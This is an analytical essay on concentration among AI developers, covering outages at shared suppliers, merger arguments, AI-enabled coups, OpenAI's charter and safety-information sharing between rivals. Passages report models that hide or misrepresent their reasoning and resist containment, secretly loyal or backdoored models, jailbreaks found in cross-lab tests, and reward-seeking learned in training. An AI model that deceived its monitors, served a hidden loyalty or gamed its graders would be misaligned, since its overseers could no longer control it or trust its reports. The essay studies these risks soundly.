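### Outages at shared suppliers

The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, which lasted more than 14 hours, shows how a supplier's failure can spread. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek) traces it to a timing error in an automated system, which left a database service in Amazon's Northern Virginia region without a working internet address. The failure spread to the services that start new servers, distribute traffic and check users' identities. It disrupted ChatGPT, Snapchat, Slack and some of Amazon's own products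 for users far beyond that region.

Buying from two suppliers doesn't help if one depends on the other. In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a faulty settings update around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic, lost several services, including one that runs AI models, for almost two and a half hours because it stored essential data on a system that failed when Google's did.

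It is less clear why ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems on the morning of 3 September 2026. Claude's problems lasted almost three hours, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed in 34 minutes, although more errors followed. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that xAI's parent company confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners". The parent company was already renting its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, 2026).

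That arrangement makes a shared cause plausible for Claude and Grok, whose problems began within minutes of each other. Anthropic mentioned only an "infrastructure issue", and no company has confirmed a link. OpenAI's problems started more than an hour later. Customers switching from Claude could in principle have overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI didn't mention this in its explanation.

ChatGPT and Claude had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes on the morning of 3 September, but this could also have been a coincidence. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, which means about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If the two failed independently, both would be down for 0.36% × 0.6% of the time, or about three minutes in 90 days. One 34-minute overlap every three years would produce the same average, so a single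 overlap is weak evidence of a common cause.

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* observes that separate failures at the same time can disrupt users much as a shared failure would. The cause matters more for planning, because a coincidence will seldom recur, while a shared dependency will keep causing joint failures until someone removes it.

### The case for a few large providers

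A large provider can afford spare equipment, round-the-clock engineers and several suppliers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it rents computing power from many companies.

Suppose each of ten small providers is down 1% of the time and a single large one is down 0.1% of the time. A customer loses about 88 hours a year with a small provider and 9 with the large one. But all the large provider's customers lose the same 9 hours. A person drafting emails should prefer the large provider. A city whose hospitals normally cover for one another might reasonably accept more total downtime to avoid having them all lose service at once.

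Central control also speeds up repairs. On 23 November 2026, one fault caused errors across all of Anthropic's current models. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic deployed a fix 18 minutes after the problems began and that service looked normal an hour later. Customers didn't have to install anything, whereas a flaw in an open-weight model can persist in copies that users never update.

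But a central update can spread a fault as quickly as a repair. In November 2025, Cloudflare sent an oversized file across its network, causing more than three hours of serious disruption. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Exchange Online email service failed for nearly a day in November 2026, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes. Microsoft blamed two software bugs. The US director of national intelligence linked that and other outages the same week to companies patching far more security flaws now that AI finds so many. Providers can limit this danger by sending each update to a small share of customers first, though this delays urgent repairs for everyone else.

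### Backup providers and diverse models

Whether a remedy works depends on what the systems share:

| Remedy | One developer's service fails | Models make the same mistake | A shared supplier fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same developer | Only if the fault is confined to one model | Helps least | No |
| A model from another developer | Yes | Only where its errors differ | Only if it uses other suppliers |
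| An open-weight model on the customer's own computers | Yes | Only where its errors differ | Usually |
| Software tests or human experts | For some tasks | Yes, if they can detect the mistake | For some tasks |

A customer whose backup for Claude Opus was a smaller Claude model had no working backup on 23 November. Using a second developer can also help customers who lose a supplier for non-technical reasons. After its dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of War moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. The department said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026).

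How much a second provider helps depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose two providers are each down 1% of the time and a customer can switch between them instantly. If they fail independently, the customer is without service for less than an hour a year. If half of each provider's downtime coincides with the other's, the customer is without service for about 44 hours a year, five times as long as with the single large provider in the earlier example. Tauschek therefore advises businesses to list the cloud company, region, network and login service behind each model before counting two models as independent.

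The backup also needs enough spare capacity to serve the failed provider's customers. If three equal providers each use 70% of their capacity and one fails, dividing its customers evenly between the other two would push each to 105%, and they may fail as well. If each had been using 60%, the remaining two would reach only 90%. Spare capacity is expensive when chips are scarce, so customers should also be able to delay less urgent work and save unfinished tasks. Automatic retries need limits, because thousands of programs repeating failed requests can overload a service that is still working.

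None of this helps with shared mistakes. The obvious remedy for those is to have a different model review the work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. Two reviews by the same model that had produced the work found 42.7% of them. Replacing one of those reviews with a review by a strong model from another developer raised the figure to 56.7%. But that was not significantly better than two reviews by the strong outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from using a different model. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

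Developers' names are a poor guide to how differently their models behave. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing how models behave and checking whether that comparison predicts joint failures. A business can do a simple version of this by collecting its main model's known errors and counting how many a proposed checker catches.

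Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system compares the results. As *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains, programmers with similar training tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way, so their programs fail together more often than they would by chance. Later work found that using several versions can still improve reliability in practice. But when the specification is at fault, correcting it will help more than adding another version.

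## Whether fewer developers would be safer

The danger of shared mistakes is a reason to want several developers whose models differ. Most of the race models favour fewer developers, because extra competitors usually increase the pressure to cut precautions. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, compares the arguments on both sides for an extreme case, in which Western countries merge their AGI efforts into a single project. Forethought guesses that the merger would do more harm than good but is very unsure. Many of the arguments also apply, less strongly, to a fall from five leading developers to three.

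### The case for fewer developers

A developer without rivals can test for an extra month without losing customers. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project might still compete and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. But it acknowledges that legislatures may fail to pass good rules, which is one way its conclusion could be wrong.

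Agreements are easier to keep among fewer companies. Suppose each company that signs a safety agreement has a 95% chance of honouring it for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them honour it is 86% with three companies and 63% with nine. Fewer companies are also easier to inspect. A regulator with 60 qualified inspectors could place 20 at each of three developers, but only six or seven at each of nine.

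With fewer developers, there would also be fewer places to steal a model from. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 23%, and one theft may be enough to put a dangerous model into circulation. A single project could spend more on security than any of the five and would probably get more help from the US government. But it would also attract more serious attacks, and if those pushed its yearly risk above 23%, the merger would make theft more likely. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has ample resources and would have a stronger motive to steal from a single project.

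### The case for several developers

A merged project would have more money, chips and staff than any one company has now, and it would face fewer checks. No Western rival would have both the expertise to notice misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. The project would be under little pressure to sell its best systems cheaply or widely, so everyone else would have weaker AI than if several companies were competing for their business. Forethought also expects the project to be closer to the US government, because a president's attention is limited and a single project wouldn't have to share it with rival projects.

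The government could limit some of this with rules, such as forbidding the project to lobby politicians or requiring it to let many companies adapt and resell its models. Forethought doubts that such rules would last. A monopoly has no competitors to lose customers to, so it could abandon a rule without loss unless somebody were strong enough to enforce it.

Separate developers also try different safety methods. If three developers each have their own method of keeping advanced AI under control, and each method has an independent 40% chance of working, there is a 78% chance that at least one will work. A single project could pay for all three lines of research, but its managers might settle on a favourite early, and outsiders would have less evidence to challenge their choice.

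If the leading developer makes a recoverable mistake, customers and governments can turn to another developer. But suppose each of three developers has an independent 10% chance of building a system that escapes control and causes a worldwide disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is about 27%, and the other developers' greater care would not undo the damage. Having several developers therefore helps with errors that people can correct, such as a poor safety method or an abusive contract, but increases the danger from errors that they can't.

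### What depends on how close rivals are

Several parts of Forethought's comparison depend on the gap between competitors. Merging Western companies removes the most competitive pressure when they are closely matched, and little when one already has a long lead.

A larger lead over China would give the United States more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Pooling all Western computing power might extend that lead, but a merged project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own developers. If the United States were six months ahead, and pooling added four months while bureaucracy took away two and China's response took away three, the lead would shrink to five months. Theft could wipe out the lead. Forethought therefore can't tell whether a merger would make this race better or worse. By the public measure Raschka used, the best Chinese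 open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026, which would leave even a unified Western project little time to pause.

Rivals protect best against abuse of power when they are close behind the leader. If AI that speeds up its own development gave one company an overwhelming lead, four weaker companies would be a poor safeguard. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the most extreme version, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. Close competition therefore increases one of the two main dangers, that companies rush, while reducing the other, that one company dominates everyone else.

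Some rules could keep the leading developer from getting too far ahead. Forethought suggests outside oversight of how it trains and uses its systems, cheap public access to models nearly as good as its best, and a duty to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of its best model's effective computing power. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Korinek has estimated, this duty would keep rivals within about a year of the leader. The current gap is probably much shorter, so the duty would matter only if the leader pulled further ahead. It would also increase the risk of theft, because more companies would hold the weights of powerful models.

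Forethought's overall conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from loss of control below 10%. Suppose a merger would cut this chance by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the starting risk is 10%, the merger removes 2 points of risk and adds 3, but if it is 40%, the merger removes 8 and adds 3. Someone who considers loss of control likely can therefore accept the rest of Forethought's reasoning and still favour a merger.

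### AI-enabled coups

The worst abuse of concentrated power would be a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

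The danger could come from a head of state who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. The replacement could happen gradually and for respectable reasons, since machines may be cheaper and may spare soldiers' lives. By the time the leader gives an illegal order, too few people may be left in the chain of command to refuse it.

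A secret loyalty is harder to detect. The head of an AI company, or a few senior staff, could train a model to serve them while behaving normally in tests. An army might then install the model in its robots without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis. If AI also does most of the work of building the next model, the compromised model could pass on its secret loyalty, so one act of sabotage could affect many later systems.

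A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons, planning or persuasion. An insider with enough computing power could run thousands of copies, which would do the work of a large expert staff without reporting the insider's plans to a journalist. The group could build up its power for months before it attempted anything openly illegal.

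Davidson and colleagues want developers to design models that refuse to help with a coup and to enforce that rule against their own executives. They also want developers to audit models for secret loyalties, protect them from tampering, and share powerful systems with several independent bodies. They say governments should set out in advance how officials may use advanced AI, supervise the leading developers, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

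A larger number of developers would help with some of these dangers much more than others:

| Route to a coup | Main safeguards | Whether several developers help |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Limits on government use, and systems that refuse illegal orders | Little, if they all sell to the same government on its terms |
| Secret loyalty | Independent audits and several suppliers | Yes, because one tampered model would control only part of the armed forces |
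| Exclusive access | Sharing powerful systems and disclosing what they can do | Yes, if rivals are close behind |

### Objections to the coup argument

People plotting a coup with AI would need AI that reliably obeys them, and developers may not know how to build it. If developers don't, losing control to the AI itself is the more urgent problem. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant observes that a successful coup would even be a sign that developers had managed to make AI follow human intentions. The same person argues that an attempted coup would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. On that view, measures against secret loyalties would reduce the risk of both coups and AI takeover.

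The argument also assumes that machines can replace most of an army and civil service. No country is close to having such machines, and the public would notice an army replacing its soldiers with robots. This is a good reason to doubt that a coup could happen soon, but a weaker reason to wait, because a leader who already commands such an army could block the rules meant to restrain it. The early stages of exclusive access also don't require robots.

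The safeguards also create risks. Sharing a model that is very good at hacking with five organisations gives criminals and spies five targets. A model that obeys the law may also help a leader who changes the law first, by packing a court or extending emergency powers. Governments could reduce the first risk by letting several vetted bodies use the model on guarded computers without giving them its weights. The second has no obvious technical fix, because the model would have to judge whether a formally valid law was legitimate.

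Forethought's case against a merger relies heavily on the risk of a coup. That case and the argument about coup risk come partly from the same people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, introduces Davidson as a senior research fellow at Forethought, and Finnveden commented on drafts of the organisation's comparison. No country has experienced an AI-enabled coup, so any estimate of its probability is largely a matter of judgement.

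### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that gets close to building AGI first, which would leave one fewer competitor. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves too little time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

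OpenAI once presented its promise to step aside for a competitor as an important restraint. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the promise, together with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. The charter containing the promise was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the promise was no longer prominent. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by the company's chief executive, contrasts a future in which a few hold power with one in which many do. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* observes that these principles don't mention stepping aside for a competitor. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the new principles as the guide to its work, including a promise to resist AI's potential to put power "in the hands of the few."

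The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman's remedy for concentrated power is wide access to AI, and that he does not mention a variety of competing providers. Wide access spreads the benefits of AI but leaves control with the provider. A company that serves a billion people can still change its prices, withdraw its model or alter the model's behavior for all of them.

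Even if OpenAI meant to keep the charter's promise, it would find it hard to know when to act. It would have to conclude that a competitor was both careful enough and likely to succeed first, and the charter gives no outsider the authority to make that judgement. The most obvious candidate is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) blames the deep split between the two companies for a race-like dynamic, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that their rivalry helped bring on the AI boom sooner. An executive who has spent years arguing that a competitor is reckless or hypocritical will be slow to call it safety-conscious.

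The trigger is even harder to apply when competition is close. Suppose a rival expects to reach AGI three months before OpenAI. Its chance of success within two years will pass 50% about three months before OpenAI's does. Once both companies meet this numerical test, OpenAI can reasonably believe it might still win. The promise is easiest to apply when a rival is far ahead, but by then OpenAI's help adds less and the rival already has dangerous power.

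Keeping the promise would also concentrate AI development. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used nearly half of the five leading developers' computing power. If OpenAI handed its share to Anthropic, Anthropic would have nearly twice as much as Google DeepMind. This might be worth it to end a race, but the charter doesn't specify who would oversee the combined effort.

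### The gap between internal and public models

Capability can become more concentrated even when no company merges or leaves the market. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. They said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it, which weakens a common method of monitoring them.

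Some staff think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another debate is whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security work.

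The sources are anonymous, and employees who fear for safety may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed that the gap exists when it replied, and there is public evidence for it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also attributes the hack of Hugging Face to unreleased models, which supports Anthropic's point that an internal model can still do harm outside the company.

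Suppose five developers each release a new model as soon as they finish it. Their customers, outside researchers and governments can then use roughly the same capability as the developers' own staff. If all five start to keep their best models to themselves for two years before releasing them, their market shares, and therefore the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, may not change. But a few thousand employees would have AI two years ahead of everyone else's, and within each company a much smaller group might control who could use it. Davidson and colleagues worry about this kind of exclusive access, which could arise from a sincere attempt to protect the public.

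A leader can also pull further ahead by keeping its models internal. In the earlier example of AI-driven research, a lead grew by 5% a month while rivals closed 10% of the gap, partly by studying released models. If half of the rivals' gains came from those models and the leader stopped releasing them, rivals would close only 5% a month. The lead would then stop shrinking, and it would grow if the leader's research sped up any further. Outsiders might not notice, because public rankings would still compare only the older models.

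Some people Axios interviewed favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies while offering outsiders access through products for fields such as science and mathematics. This would spread some of the benefits and give criminals fewer opportunities. It would also let the developer decide which scientists and businesses got the best help, possibly including its own competitors. Independent evaluators could offset part of this power if they could examine the internal models and report on what they can do. Releasing the models to everyone would spread power more widely, but that is a bad remedy if nobody can control them.

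### Competition as a safeguard

Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's competition chief, thinks competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But she doesn't expect competition to be enough by itself. laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026) reports that in September 2026 she warned about the high concentration of economic power and defended European regulation as a way to identify problems quickly. Two months later, she argued that the power of large technology companies poses security risks beyond the usual concerns of competition policy, according to Slashdot's *Europe Must Rethink Security As Big Tech Power Grows, EU Says* (2026).

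Competition protects customers well against harms they can see and escape, such as high prices, unreliable service or a model that favours its developer's interests. Competitors also have a motive to examine each other's products and publicise the faults. But competition is much less effective at preventing harm to bystanders or the spread of a dangerous capability that every company is racing to build. Ribera's claim is therefore more convincing about the abuse of power than about accidents during a race.

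Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has put more emphasis on the race. According to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026), the EU will bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities can help them control the pace of frontier development. The two positions are compatible in principle, since companies could accept a common limit on how fast capability rises and still compete on price, reliability and security. They would conflict if the limit prevented smaller companies from catching up, or if companies used safety talks to divide the market.

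Forethought proposes two ways to get some of the benefits of a single project without giving it complete control. In one, several developers continue to compete, but a central body must approve the training of any significantly more capable model. In the other, a single project does only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. It must then share models close to its best with many private companies, which adapt them and compete for customers. The second design removes the race to train larger models and still gives customers a choice of supplier, but every supplier would inherit any flaw in the shared model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also considers having several governments build AGI together. The partners could watch one another for signs of a secret loyalty, but only if their own experts could inspect the training.

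Each of these designs gives a central authority the power to block or build the most capable models, so the authority also needs limits. Approval by a central body is probably the least dangerous of the three, because it leaves the models, computers and staff with separate companies. A corrupt official could still favour one company by delaying its rivals, but couldn't use the most advanced AI without that company's help.

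## Joint safety research and information sharing between rivals

Rival developers can learn from one another's safety work without merging or giving a central authority control of their models. A developer that finds a way around its own safeguards can warn a rival with almost no effort, and the rival can then check its own model for the same weakness. But the leading developers have published little evidence of how much they share or what the sharing has achieved.

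### Why a finding is worth sharing

Suppose finding a serious weakness costs $1 million in staff time, and fixing it saves each of six developers $400,000 in expected losses. No developer would pay for the search by itself, although the six together would save $2.4 million. If they all searched separately, they would spend $6 million to find the same weakness.

Sharing findings saves work only if the models have weaknesses in common, and some clearly do. In one test, OpenAI (2025) told its own models and Anthropic's to act as maths tutors that guide students without giving away the answer, then tried to persuade them to reveal it. The most successful prompt, in which the user calmly posed as a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson, worked on six of the seven models. A company that learned of that prompt from a rival could have tested its own models against it in minutes.

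Companies can also share ideas for tests. Anthropic thinks there are too many possible test scenarios for any one research team to explore, according to VentureBeat.

A developer benefits when its rivals have fewer serious accidents. In the two-developer game, each developer loses 100 if there is an accident, whoever caused it. If a warning cuts the rival's chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, the sender's expected loss falls by 5, even if it gets nothing in return. But after a minor failure, the rival's customers may switch to the company that withheld a warning. Self-interest therefore gives developers more reason to share information about catastrophic risks than about everyday faults, so customers can't count on it to make products more reliable.

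### What holds companies back

A useful account of a failure often reveals how a company trains its model or how its safeguards work, and companies are wary of disclosing this even to people who don't compete with them. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they worry about trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, but it also gives a company a respectable excuse to withhold results that are merely embarrassing.

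Some safety findings also make models more capable. A method that stops an agent from losing track of its instructions during a long task makes the agent both safer and easier to sell. A company that shares the method gives up part of its lead and may speed up the race between developers. Other findings are dangerous if misused, since anyone who reads a precise description of a jailbreak can use it.

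A developer that reports a weakness admits that its earlier tests missed it, and creates a document that a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer might later obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that runs the main sharing scheme, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. It also argues that companies will share less if taking part triggers a legal duty to report to the government. That argument has some force for early warnings and near misses, but it is weaker for serious incidents, which the public has a right to hear about even if companies would prefer to discuss them privately.

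Companies may also take more than they give. Suppose contributing costs a member $2 million a year in staff time and legal exposure, while the other members' reports are worth $5 million a year to it. If the penalty for being caught holding back is a year's expulsion, contributing is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is above 40%. A longer expulsion would lower that threshold. But the other members can't easily see what a company has discovered and kept to itself, so the real chance may be small.

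### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 (Frontier Model Forum, *Publications*). The same six companies were still its members in June 2026, when its executive director testified before a US congressional committee (Meserole, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members.

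Members of the Frontier Model Forum must be able to build or widely deploy frontier models, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model generously, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Since the best Chinese open-weight models are about three months behind the frontier, their developers would probably meet the technical test. The requirement for a safety record is harder to meet. It gives members some assurance about who will read their reports, but it can also exclude the companies that have the most to learn from them.

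Members' fees fund the Forum, and its board consists of one executive from each member. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. According to figures cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 million on cloud computing about every hour and a half in 2025. A budget of the Forum's size may cover meetings and a secure messaging channel, but it wouldn't pay for much research.

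Research money comes mainly from a separate AI Safety Fund of about $12 million, which the four founding companies and several philanthropic donors created in late 2023. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with laboratory photographs. The group SecureBio built the test to measure whether a model could help someone do dangerous work, and safety teams at any company can now use it. A second grant produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, which must be reviewed before publication in case they are themselves hazardous.

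By the end of July 2026, the Forum had also published 18 short briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from biological danger thresholds to whether people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. These are useful to a new safety team at any company, member or not. But they contain what members are willing to say jointly in public, so they are likely to lag behind what the most careful member does.

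### The 2025 information-sharing agreement

In March 2025, all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share information that they would not normally publish. It covers three kinds:

| What a member reports | Examples |
|---|---|
| Flaws in models | Jailbreaks, and poisoned data that corrupts a model in training |
| Threats to models | Likely attackers, their methods, and signs of an intrusion |
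| Dangerous capabilities | Help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or acting without human control |

Only member companies receive the reports, not governments, independent researchers or other developers. The Forum plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership and is exploring what it could share with governments. Recipients may use a report for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as training a model to resist a known attack or improving the systems that detect misuse. They may not use it solely to improve a product. That limit must be difficult to enforce, because engineers can't forget what they have read about a rival's model when they return to other work.

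The scheme started cautiously, with information that was already public. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes early trials in which the Forum briefed researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. The briefings got this information to the right people faster.

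Members have since exchanged more sensitive material, including collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. In May, the Forum said the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives an example of an improvement or the number of reports, so readers cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or two of them send most of the reports. The Forum could, without helping attackers, publish how many reports each member sends, how often recipients find the same flaw in their own models, and how long they take to fix it.

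The members also have a use for the channel that protects their profits more directly. In adversarial distillation, a company trains its own model on a large number of a rival's answers without permission. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real* reports, drawing on Bloomberg's coverage, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they would use the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that do this. Meserole justifies this on safety grounds, because distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a fair point, but distillation also creates cheaper competitors. The announcement shows that the three companies can cooperate quickly against a common rival, but it gives less evidence about whether they would share a finding that helped only the public.

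Meserole also asked Congress for clearer guidance on what competition law allows companies to share. He argues that the hacking skills of the 2026 models fit a trend researchers had followed for nearly two years, yet surprised many policymakers. His testimony suggests another gap in the present arrangement, since a channel limited to six companies does little to prevent such surprises.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

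In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI accessed Claude through the public developer interface, so it could study the models' answers and written reasoning but not their weights. Each company switched off some outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests.

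OpenAI tested four things: whether a model follows the developer's instructions when a user contradicts them, whether it resists jailbreaks, whether it hallucinates (confidently states falsehoods), and whether it schemes (deceives people to achieve a goal). Claude did best at following the developer's instructions over the user's, but was generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the best results.

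The hallucination tests showed the clearest difference in design. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, and the Claude models refused as many as 70% of them. The rate varied by subject. On music and entertainment, Opus 4 refused 62% of questions and got half of the rest right, while Sonnet 4 refused 81% and got a quarter of the rest right. Those rates imply the following results for every 100 questions:

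| | Refused | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 62 | 19 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 5 | 14 |

Sonnet 4 gave fewer false answers, but the answers it did give were less likely to be correct. Which model is better depends on how much a mistake matters. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *w* points, Opus 4 scores higher as long as *w* is below 3. Opus 4 is the better choice for a pub quiz, but a lawyer might prefer Sonnet 4 or, better still, a model that can look things up.

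OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often than the Claude models and made more false statements. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more answers containing an error. On the general factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. The companies apparently made different choices about when a model should attempt an answer, and neither had a clear advantage in knowing the facts.

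Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models produced more serious findings. VentureBeat reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse, giving detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic also judged o3 to be better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. Each company published some results that favoured its competitor, which makes the exercise more credible.

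The results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies, as OpenAI itself warns, for several reasons:

- In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its staff had designed to defeat its own models. If two models each fall for 5% of possible attacks, but mostly different ones, a test made of attacks that beat the first will make the second look much safer.
- OpenAI's models accept a separate message from the developer, and Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left it out. When OpenAI put the message back in the maths tutor test, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.
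- An automated grader sometimes marked a polite redirection as a failure, and it made this mistake more often with Claude.
- On the questions about people, one wrong detail made a whole answer count as false. The models also do very well on such questions when they can search the web, as most users would let them.

The main benefit was that people with different assumptions wrote the tests for each company's models. OpenAI valued Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing and other unusual situations, which its own tests had neglected. But it also said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when it published the results, so customers choosing a model that week learned little about the newest one.

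Joint testing between the companies has not become routine. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic as saying it expects such closely coordinated work to remain "a small part" of its safety testing. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two had come close to a new agreement. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) says the deal reached contract drafting before it collapsed, and blames a structural trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. That claim is too strong, since the 2025 exercise was voluntary and took place, but the collapse does show that the exercise's success did not oblige the companies to continue.

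Tests between rivals are particularly vulnerable to loss of access. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools the same month the results appeared, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. A company can have a legitimate commercial reason to shut out a competitor, but doing so also stops the safety tests. An independent evaluator is less likely to lose access for that reason, though it still needs the developer's permission.

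### Joint basic research

Companies give up less when their researchers collaborate on a general question than when they expose a particular product. For example, all developers that use reinforcement learning need to know which habits it might strengthen by accident. In this method, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

One hypothesis is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across many of them. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will score highly and producing it, whether or not that is what the user needs.

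A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this is plausible. Suppose a company can run 10,000 training attempts. If it divides them evenly among ten tasks, a trick that works on only one task has at most 1,000 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 tasks, that falls to ten. A habit of pleasing the grader can earn a reward on all 10,000 attempts either way, so its advantage over any single trick rises from tenfold to a thousandfold, even though nobody intended to encourage it.

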